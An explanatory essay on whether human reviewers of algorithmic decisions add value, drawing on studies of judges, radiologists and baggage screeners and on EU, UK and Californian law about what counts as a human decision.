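Even if CMS published how often WISeR clinicians disagree with the software and how often the software is wrong, we couldn't tell from those two figures whether the clinicians improve the decisions. Two reviewers can disagree with the software equally often and get very different results.

### Two reviewers, 50 overrides each

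Suppose the software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right. Two reviewers each go through all 1,000 and override 50. The first picks her 50 at random. Since nine in ten recommendations are right, she reverses about 45 right ones and 5 wrong ones, which leaves 900 − 45 + 5 = 860 correct decisions. The second overrides only wrong recommendations and ends with 950 correct decisions.

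| | Random overrides | Well-chosen overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 95% | 95% |
| Right recommendations overridden | 45 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 5 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Final accuracy | 86% | 95% |

When there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer, so overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct. That standard is hard to meet when the software is accurate. If the software is right 90% of the time, overriding a randomly chosen recommendation has a 10% chance of being correct, and if it is right 99% of the time, the chance is 1%.

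The break-even point moves if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as a wrongful approval, overriding refusals is worthwhile as long as more than one in five of the overrides is correct.

Real decision-makers can differ in a similar way. In the US, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and in some cities an algorithm first recommends release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges whose overrides improved on the algorithm's recommendations with judges whose overrides were worse than the recommendations. Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants.

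Override rates can also change for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by released defendants hardly changed.

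Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a period in which judges saw recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, possibly because judges who follow a recommendation get less blame if the defendant commits a crime. This effect may be unusually large. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes the overall effect of such tools on pretrial and sentencing decisions as modest or nonexistent.

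### Time per record

Review time is most useful for showing that a reviewer did not exercise judgement, as with the 1.2 seconds Cigna reportedly spent per denial. An employer can work out a minimum by timing how long a competent person needs to open and read the necessary documents, then look for decisions that took less time than that.

Above that minimum, we can learn much less from the time spent. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions for chest X-rays. The radiologists spent about 4% longer on each patient, but their assessments didn't become more accurate on average.

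Average review time can also hide unread files. A reviewer who averages two minutes per claim may have spent four minutes on half of them and never opened the rest. If managers start to judge her by time, she can leave a file open without reading it.

### A judgement before and after

An employer can also ask the reviewer for her own decision first, then show her the recommendation and let her change her mind. If the right answer is known, the employer can measure how often she corrects a mistake after seeing good advice and how often she keeps a right answer after seeing bad advice. The study of dermatology doctors and cited sources measured both.

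This method also shows whether a reviewer who agrees with the software changed her mind after seeing its recommendation. Suppose the software recommends refusing a claim and the reviewer refuses it. She reached that answer herself if she had already decided to refuse, but not if she had decided to pay.

The reviewer first has to judge the record without help, which uses up the time the software was supposed to save, so it makes sense to do this only for a random sample of records. Her first answer may also affect her second, since she might stick to it to seem consistent. Or she might give the first answer little thought because she knows help is coming.

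Agarwal and colleagues dealt with this by running their experiment in three ways. Some radiologists read each patient's X-ray only once, with AI predictions for some patients and not for others. A second group read the same X-rays with and without the predictions, at least two weeks apart to give them time to forget the images. A third group assessed each X-ray first without AI and then with it. The researchers found no sign that the order affected the quality of the assessments, although radiologists got faster as they became familiar with the interface.

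### Seeded errors and airport baggage

The most direct test is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports have done something similar for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reports that the US aviation regulator was introducing Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional images of guns and other threats to the X-rays that baggage screeners see. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspection.

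The system projects a stored image of a weapon or bomb onto the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener suspects a threat, she presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a test. She then re-examines the bag without the projected image. The tests give her a score and also practice, which is useful because real bombs are very rare and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see.

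Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones, using a measure called reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of luck. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. For decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average.

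The researchers then compared screeners' scores on the projected images with their results in covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

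One reason may be that some of the tests look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 projected images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray but 8% of those projected onto a bag.

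At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, either because screeners improved or because they had come to recognise the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the tests became worse at distinguishing between them. By the last six months, a screener would have needed to take 324 tests for their score to reach a reliability of 0.8, and 82% had taken fewer.

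### Planting errors among records

A claims department could run the same kind of test but would have to change the design. The X-ray machines in the airport study had no automated explosive detection, so screeners looked for threats on their own. To find out whether a reviewer will disagree with software, the insurer has to attach a wrong recommendation to a claim whose correct answer it knows. Old claims that several experts have already settled would probably look more convincing than invented ones. The insurer would also have to remove each test claim before anyone received a payment or a refusal letter.

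A test that plants wrong recommendations should plant some right ones too. The airport data contained only hits and misses for the projected threats, so a screener who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score. Similarly, a claims reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every seeded error. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, the first reviewer catches 5% of wrong recommendations and overturns 5% of right ones, while the second catches 50% and overturns none.

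A small test could still give a misleading catch rate. If the second reviewer caught 10 out of 20 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate would run from 27% to 73%. With 50 out of 100, it would run from 40% to 60%. If she handles 50 records a day and one of them contains a seeded error, it would take 100 working days, or about five months, to test her on 100 errors.

Adding errors may also make reviewers more alert. If 1% of the software's recommendations are wrong and the insurer adds another 2%, reviewers see errors three times as often. The added alertness is a good reason to keep the tests running, but it means the catch rate doesn't show what share of errors reviewers would catch if the tests stopped.

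Reviewers may learn to spot the kinds of error their managers think of planting and still miss others. The insurer therefore also needs the random audits of cleared claims described earlier, which can reveal mistakes nobody expected.

### Measuring responsibility in bits

Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a more general measure in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. The measure compares how uncertain we are about the final action before and after we learn what the software did. The person adds nothing if we can predict the action exactly from the software's output, and the outcome depends entirely on the person if the output doesn't help us predict it at all.

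Call the software's output Y and the final action Z. For a system like the one in the example, the measure is

responsibility = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. To calculate it, we multiply the probability p of each possible outcome by log₂ p, add up the results and change the sign. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final action, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the software's output.

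Suppose that the 1,000 recommendations are evenly split between yes and no, and that each reviewer overrides 25 of each. The final decisions are then also evenly split, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, there is a 95% chance that the reviewer followed it and a 5% chance that she didn't:

H(Z|Y) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29

Both reviewers therefore score 0.29, although one ends at 86% accuracy and the other at 95%. The formula doesn't include which decisions were right, so the score measures the reviewer's influence, not the quality of the decisions. Douer and Meyer don't claim that it measures quality. They call it causal responsibility, meaning the person's share in determining what happens.

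A reviewer who ignored the software and tossed a coin would get the maximum score of 1, with 50% accuracy. A reviewer who corrected all 100 errors and introduced none would score only 0.47. An employer who rewarded high scores would therefore encourage reviewers to disagree with good recommendations.

A low score doesn't prove that the reviewer deferred to the software either. If she and the software are both good at the job, they will usually agree, even if she never looks at the recommendation. Douer and Meyer count only the person's unique contribution, so she gets no credit for answers that the software would also have given. The before-and-after method could show that she had reached those answers herself.

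The measure can help to expose nominal sign-off where the software is often wrong. In the earlier example, the software flagged 5,750 of 100,000 insurance claims, and 4,950 of the flagged claims were honest. Reviewers would score 0.50 across all 100,000 claims if they released all the honest ones, but 0.05 if they released only 5% of the flagged claims.

However, the insurer would have to include the cleared claims in the calculation. The software gives the same answer for every flagged claim, so if the insurer looked only at those, knowing the answer wouldn't reduce the uncertainty at all, and any reviewer who overrode even one flag would score 1.

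Douer and Meyer applied the model to weapons that select targets and need an operator's approval. They found that the operator's share was often low even when the operator had major functions, and concluded that broad policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading. Their calculations assume that the system stays stable over time and that the operator behaves rationally and knows the automation's reliability, which few claims reviewers know.

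### Do people and AI do better together?

To find out whether reviewers improve decisions, we need to compare the decisions they make using the software with those the software makes alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered over 100 experimental studies that allowed this comparison. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them brought gains where people alone were better than the AI, and losses where the AI alone was better.

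Most of the AI in those studies was of older kinds. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update that covers only generative AI, such as language models (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*):

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

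An insurer deciding whether to give its reviewers software should look at the first row, which is encouraging. If it already has the software and wants to know whether the reviewers still add anything, the second row is more relevant. Many experiments can't be used to answer that question because they never tested the AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update included that test.

Comparison with the better of the two is also a harsh test. The researchers pick the better performer using results from the same experiment, so when people and AI are about equally good, the standard is the score of whichever did better by chance. The average also covers very different tasks, including creative ones, and the effects varied widely, so it can't predict what would happen in a particular claims department. In decision-making tasks, which are closer to reviewing records, the AI alone did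 significantly better than people alone.

The update itself used AI-assisted screening. AI agents sorted 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the titles and abstracts, and selected 420 papers after reading the full texts. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step, which they acknowledge is too few to show how many suitable studies the agents missed.

Combinations of a person and an AI did better when the two divided the work. The researchers didn't assign this arrangement at random, so it may not have caused the better results.

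### Why radiologists gained nothing from a good tool

The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues helps explain how good advice can fail to improve decisions. They recruited 227 radiologists and used the cases of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone or with AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. They then estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad kinds of abnormality.

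Five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital had assessed the same patients, and the researchers used their combined opinion as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When participants could see the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to those predictions but became no more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced participants' errors by 4%.

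Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues identified two mistakes behind this. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as separate from their own even though both came from the same X-ray. In the model that fit best, a radiologist's final judgement was roughly

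log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(her own odds) + 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

whereas someone who weighed independent evidence perfectly would use 1 for both numbers. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence favours disease by 4 to 1. If the AI has noticed something new, the probability should rise to 50%. If it has only picked up the same shadow that she has already taken into account, it should stay at 20%. The formula gives about 30% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

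Agarwal and colleagues use the term "automation neglect" for people's tendency to underuse software on average. This doesn't contradict the experiments in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists, because a radiologist can give too little weight to good advice and still be too easily swayed by bad advice.

The researchers also calculated who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction. The best arrangement usually gave the case to the AI alone or to a radiologist who couldn't see the prediction. Even when missing a disease had very serious consequences, radiologists read only 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's help. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more of them should have seen the predictions.

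These results depend on the five experts being right, since there is often no definitive test for the conditions involved. The participants also learned about the tool only from written instructions, a video and 50 example cases, and longer training might produce better results. But the experiment suggests that showing every prediction to every reviewer is a poor default.

### What happened when judges overrode an algorithm

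The study of bail judges has the advantage of using real decisions. It also had to deal with the selective labels problem, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have missed a hearing or committed a new crime if released.

Angelova and colleagues got around this by studying a large mid-Atlantic city that assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, so each judge should get a similar mix. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low risk score, and their results indicate how the whole low-risk group would behave if released, including those whom stricter judges jail. The researchers used these results to estimate how much misconduct there would be if the court released everyone below a given score.

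They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Otherwise, a strict judge would seem skilled simply because she jailed more people. Suppose she releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 miss a hearing or get arrested. If only 12 of the 70 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, her overrides made the decisions worse.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, but results varied widely between judges. About 90% did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random, like the first reviewer in the earlier example. Angelova and colleagues (2025) kept the 90% figure in the journal version.

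The better judges were similar to the others in age, politics and experience, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else who had committed a serious violent crime while on release.

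The method depends on estimates for people who stayed in jail, so the exact percentages could be off. The researchers got similar results when they tried several other estimation methods and definitions of misconduct. Courts also record only the crimes that lead to an arrest, so any bias in policing affects both the algorithm and the standard by which the researchers judge it.

### Should a reviewer who lowers accuracy stay?

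The reviewer who overrides at random reduces the number of correct decisions in every 1,000 from 900 to 860. In a benefits office, 40 more people would get the wrong decision because a human looked at their case. It would be hard to justify keeping her just to reassure the public that a person is involved. Angelova and colleagues think that automating bail release decisions could substantially reduce misconduct.

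Removing every judge's discretion would also stop the 10% whose overrides help from making them. A court could restrict only the weaker judges, but it would need a lot of data to identify them, since weaker judges override about as often as good ones. An employer could instead follow Agarwal and colleagues and remove human review only where the software's confidence is high and its record is good. It would then need random audits to check whether that confidence was still justified.

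Defenders of human review reply that average accuracy leaves out things that matter, such as how unusual cases are handled. If one record in 2,000 is of a kind new to the software, a study of 1,000 decisions will probably include none, and then it can't show whether a person would have handled such a record better. The results for the best judges support this argument, since those judges seem to have noticed relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have.

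But people also tend to think a case is unusual when it isn't. The weaker judges put too much weight on details such as an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. If an employer keeps reviewers because they can handle exceptions, it should test that ability by including some exceptions among its seeded errors.

Another omission is contestability, the affected person's ability to challenge the decision and get an answer. A claimant who is wrongly refused needs someone who will listen to her, look at new evidence and change the result. That is a stronger reason to have people available with the authority to do this than to have someone approve all 1,000 recommendations beforehand, particularly if approving them leaves less time for people who object. In the Robodebt scheme, tribunal members who heard appeals, and who hadn't approved any of the original debts, spotted the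 faulty income averaging.

Accountability is harder to separate from the signature, because many people want a named person to answer for a decision that harms them. Yet Douer and Meyer warn that the law may hold someone fully responsible for an outcome that she had little power to change. If a reviewer has ten seconds per file and gets into trouble for disagreeing, her name on the decision mainly protects whoever designed the process. The manager who chose the software, the threshold and the time limit influenced all 1,000 decisions, so it would be fairer to hold him to account.

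## What must a person do for the law to count the decision as human?

A reviewer's signature can affect which rules apply to a decision, as well as who gets the blame for it. European data-protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone. Most of those restrictions do not apply if a person makes the decision, so companies have a good reason to say that one did. Courts and regulators have had to work out what a person must do for the decision to count as human.

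### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's Court of Justice treats the right as a prohibition, so a company can violate it even if nobody complains.

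There are three exceptions. A company can let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health records.

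Article 22 doesn't apply if a person is properly involved before the decision. Otherwise, the company needs an exception, and a person may have to get involved afterwards if the affected individual asks.

In guidelines they revised in 2018, European regulators tried to stop companies from exploiting the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" on everything. As Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, that person should also consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the software's profiles without any real influence on the result doesn't count.

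Some of the American reviewers described earlier would have failed this test, for different reasons. Michigan's examiners had to follow the same logic trees as the computer, so they had no authority to reach another answer. Cigna's doctors had the authority and the training, but nobody can consider a patient's data in 1.2 seconds. The clinician who never saw the physiotherapy letter on page 140 is a harder case, because she considered everything on her screen. A court would have to decide whether "all the relevant data" includes evidence that the software failed to extract.

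### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

*To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

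Many suppliers of screening software could say the same. But in CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the judges went through the three conditions of Article 22 and found that producing the score met them all:

- There must be a decision. The judges read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability.
- It must be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated.
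- It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a score that is too low leads to a refusal in almost all cases.

Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The judges were worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA wouldn't have made a decision. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

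Under the judgment, SCHUFA can still produce credit scores if one of the three exceptions applies. The German court seriously doubted that the national law on scoring provided one, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production.

The judgment also doesn't specify how strongly a bank must rely on a score. Refusing applicants with low scores in "almost all cases" was enough here, but it's unclear whether refusing 60% of them would be. A high refusal rate isn't conclusive, since a good loan officer and a good score will usually agree. The bank would need other evidence, such as the loan officer's own assessment of some applications before she saw the score.

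It is also uncertain how far the SCHUFA judgment applies when the same company produces the score and makes the decision. The court's argument about a gap in legal protection is weaker there, since the company can explain its own software. But the court's broad definition of a decision doesn't depend on how many companies are involved. An insurer whose reviewers refuse nearly every claim its software flags would be unwise to assume that SCHUFA applies only to credit agencies.

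### Uber: two employees and no evidence

SCHUFA concerned how much software contributed to a decision. Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined the human contribution in four drivers' challenge to Uber's closure of their accounts over alleged fraud.

According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of a risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information. On paper, this is better than many of the arrangements described so far.

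A lower court had accepted Uber's process in 2021. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, and the court concluded from Uber's explanation that there had been "meaningful human intervention". Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) report that the same court did order Ola, a rival company, to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had done so.

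The appeal judges wanted evidence that Uber's process had worked as described. They found that the human reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", in a translation quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the risk team worked in Kraków, and the court had no examples or figures showing that the team spoke to drivers after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. For three of the four drivers, the court concluded that software alone had made the decision.

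The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account. The court thought the interview made real human involvement plausible.

An interview is useful evidence because it can bring out facts that the software doesn't have. But an employee can hear those facts and still just follow the software's suggestion, and it's possible to examine a file carefully without phoning the driver. Uber failed to show that its Kraków team had used its judgement, though the ruling doesn't prove that the team never did. That failure is a good reason for a company to record what its reviewers looked at and how often they disagreed with the software.

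The fourth driver's case also shows a weakness in the law. The court ordered Uber to give the other three drivers meaningful information about the automated decisions, but not the fourth, because it limited this right to decisions made solely by software. According to Metikoš, the information had to cover the factors involved and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber argued that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court didn't accept that as a reason to withhold everything.

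Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's data-protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision wasn't fully automated. The objection seems right, because under the Dutch approach a company that adds just enough human involvement avoids both the prohibition and the duty to explain the software, even if its decision rests mostly on the software's output.

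### The suspension before the review

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending and closing drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority counted temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent suspensions for low customer ratings, as automated decisions. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these suspensions.

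Uber has appealed. In Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), the company says it dropped the policies years ago and that its safeguards include human review and a chance to appeal. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions* reports Uber's claim that fraud suspensions were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. Uber also denies ever automating permanent closures.

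Even if Uber is right about the permanent closures, the authority's view of the temporary ones matters for other kinds of screening. A suspended driver can't earn money through the app while waiting for a person to review the case, and can't get the lost days back afterwards. A bank that automatically holds a payment until an analyst opens the alert has a similar problem. The effect on the customer may be smaller, and a court might not consider an hour's delay significant, but the bank can't defend the hold by pointing out that a person eventually decided whether to release the payment.

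### The AI Act: a person who can supervise the system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about how companies design software. They must build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
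- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The requirement to be aware of automation bias is probably the least useful of these. In the Pakistani trial, wrong recommendations misled even doctors who had taken a course on evaluating AI output. Awareness may help, but an employer could satisfy this part of the Act with a training slide without knowing whether it changed anyone's decisions.

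Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people from their faces or other biometric data. In general, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who has seen the first one's answer may simply agree with it.

For most systems, the Act doesn't require anyone to read each record. A benefits office could let software approve thousands of applications while an official monitors the system and has the power to stop it. That would count as human oversight under Article 14 of the Act, but the approvals could still be solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so complying with one law doesn't guarantee compliance with the other.

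The high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, software that scores people's creditworthiness (unless it is used to detect financial fraud), and software that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance. The Act also gives people affected by decisions based on most of the listed systems a right to an explanation of the software's role, which partly fills the gap Metikoš criticised in the original proposal.

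Organisations don't have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

### Britain and California

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but changed its version of Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

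The Act also relaxes the general rule by allowing organisations to let software make significant decisions alone, as long as they tell the people affected and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. A British company therefore has less reason than an EU one to invent a human step, because a decision made by software alone is less likely to be unlawful.

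In AI guidance that predates the 2025 Act, the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, says reviewers should play an active part, weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. An official who gets a risk score without reasons, as in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, would struggle to interpret it. To gather evidence of how reviewers work, the ICO suggests recording how often they reject the software's output and why, and testing them with deliberately misleading data. If reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't show that they really assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated.

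The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would make a smaller change to Article 22 itself. It would rewrite the right as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments and needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

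California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is narrower but more demanding. It applies to state-regulated health plans and insurers. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may still approve care without a clinician. Medicare's WISeR pilot also requires a clinician to confirm rejections on medical grounds.

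SB 1120 specifies the evidence that the clinician must consider, so an insurer couldn't defend a denial by showing only that a doctor had compared two billing codes. But it doesn't specify how long the doctor must spend, or how the state can tell whether she read the patient's history or only opened it.

### How the tests compare

| Rule | Who reviews | What they must consider | What proof is required |
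|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the regulators' guidelines | Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision | All the relevant data | The organisation must be able to show that the person had a real influence |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Trained, competent people with authority over the system, who needn't read every record | The system's limits, its output and the risk of automation bias | Documents describing the oversight measures, but no proof for each decision |
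| UK Act of 2025, with the ICO's guidance | Someone with meaningful involvement, including authority and competence to reject the recommendation | The recommendation, the available input data and other relevant factors | Evidence of real assessment, such as records of rejections and the reasons for them |
| California's SB 1120 | A licensed clinician competent in the issue | The treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her circumstances | Written clinical reasons, the name of the responsible clinician for the treating doctor, and access for state inspectors |

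None of these rules sets a minimum time per record or a minimum share of wrong recommendations that reviewers must catch. The ICO's suggestion to test reviewers with misleading data comes closest, since it resembles the seeded errors described in the last section. An organisation could probably meet the other rules with suitably qualified reviewers who read the right documents but rarely notice the software's mistakes.

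### Do these rules protect people or the software?

Ben Green thinks that such rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. He cites research suggesting that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge how reliable an algorithm is. He argues that the policies then legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions did over its model for benefit advances.

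In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the automation had contributed. A claims reviewer who has ten seconds per file and whose name is on every denial is in a similar position.

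Green proposes that agencies have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that their proposed form of human oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the plan. This would move the burden from the reviewer to the agency.

One reply to Green is that oversight rules can expose a false assurance as well as support one. Three drivers won in Amsterdam because Article 22 let them challenge Uber's claim that people had made the decisions. Without a rule that distinguished human from automated decisions, Uber's weak reviews might have had no legal consequences. The Dutch fine is also a partial answer to Elish, since the regulator fined the company and not the staff in Kraków. But such a fine doesn't stop an employer from disciplining a reviewer for a mistake she had no realistic chance of catching.

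Another reply is that a person can do more than spot software errors. An employee who interviews a driver may learn something that isn't in any database. Ji (2026) makes a related criticism in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, that research on human oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the software and pays less attention to whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision. Green's evidence that people are poor at correcting algorithms isn't evidence against a right to be heard.

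Supporters can also cite reviewers who did help, such as the hotline workers in Allegheny County, who could compare the score with information of their own. That example supports Green's demand for evidence about a particular arrangement more than it supports trusting human review in general.

Green's objection applies most strongly to rules that an organisation can satisfy by appointing and training someone, and less to the Amsterdam court's approach, which made Uber show what its reviewers had done. But even that court accepted an interview as enough, without evidence that Uber's interviews ever changed a decision.

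### 94,250 claims that nobody reads

Suppose the insurer in the running example sells private health cover in the EU and its 100,000 claims are for physiotherapy. Its software clears and immediately pays 94,250 of them, and reviewers examine the other 5,750.

No person is involved in paying the cleared claims, so the insurer can't argue that a human made those decisions. Article 22 also covers favourable decisions, and paying a claim under a contract plausibly has a legal effect. The insurer might say that automation is necessary for the contract, but it's uncertain whether that exception applies when the insurer could pay by hand. The Commission's proposal would remove this uncertainty. The claims also contain diagnoses, and for health data the contract exception isn't enough. The insurer would need the claimants' explicit consent, or a law that allows the processing for reasons of substantial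 public interest.

Someone whose claim is paid in full is unlikely to complain, and the 200 people whose fraudulent claims got through won't. Other customers bear the cost through their premiums, but Article 22 gives them no right to challenge a payment to someone else. The CJEU said in SCHUFA that a law authorising automated decisions must require measures to keep the risk of errors low. Those measures could include auditing a sample of cleared claims, but there is no explicit duty to read any of them.

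The other laws wouldn't add much here:

- **AI Act:** Checking claims for fraud isn't the same as setting prices or assessing risk for health insurance, so this software is probably not on the high-risk list. A public benefits office that used similar software to approve applications would have to comply with Article 14, but nobody would have to read each approved file.
- **UK law:** The insurer would still need explicit consent or a public-interest basis, because the claims include health data.
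- **SB 1120:** A Californian insurer could pay the claims automatically, since the ban covers only denials, delays and changes based on medical necessity.

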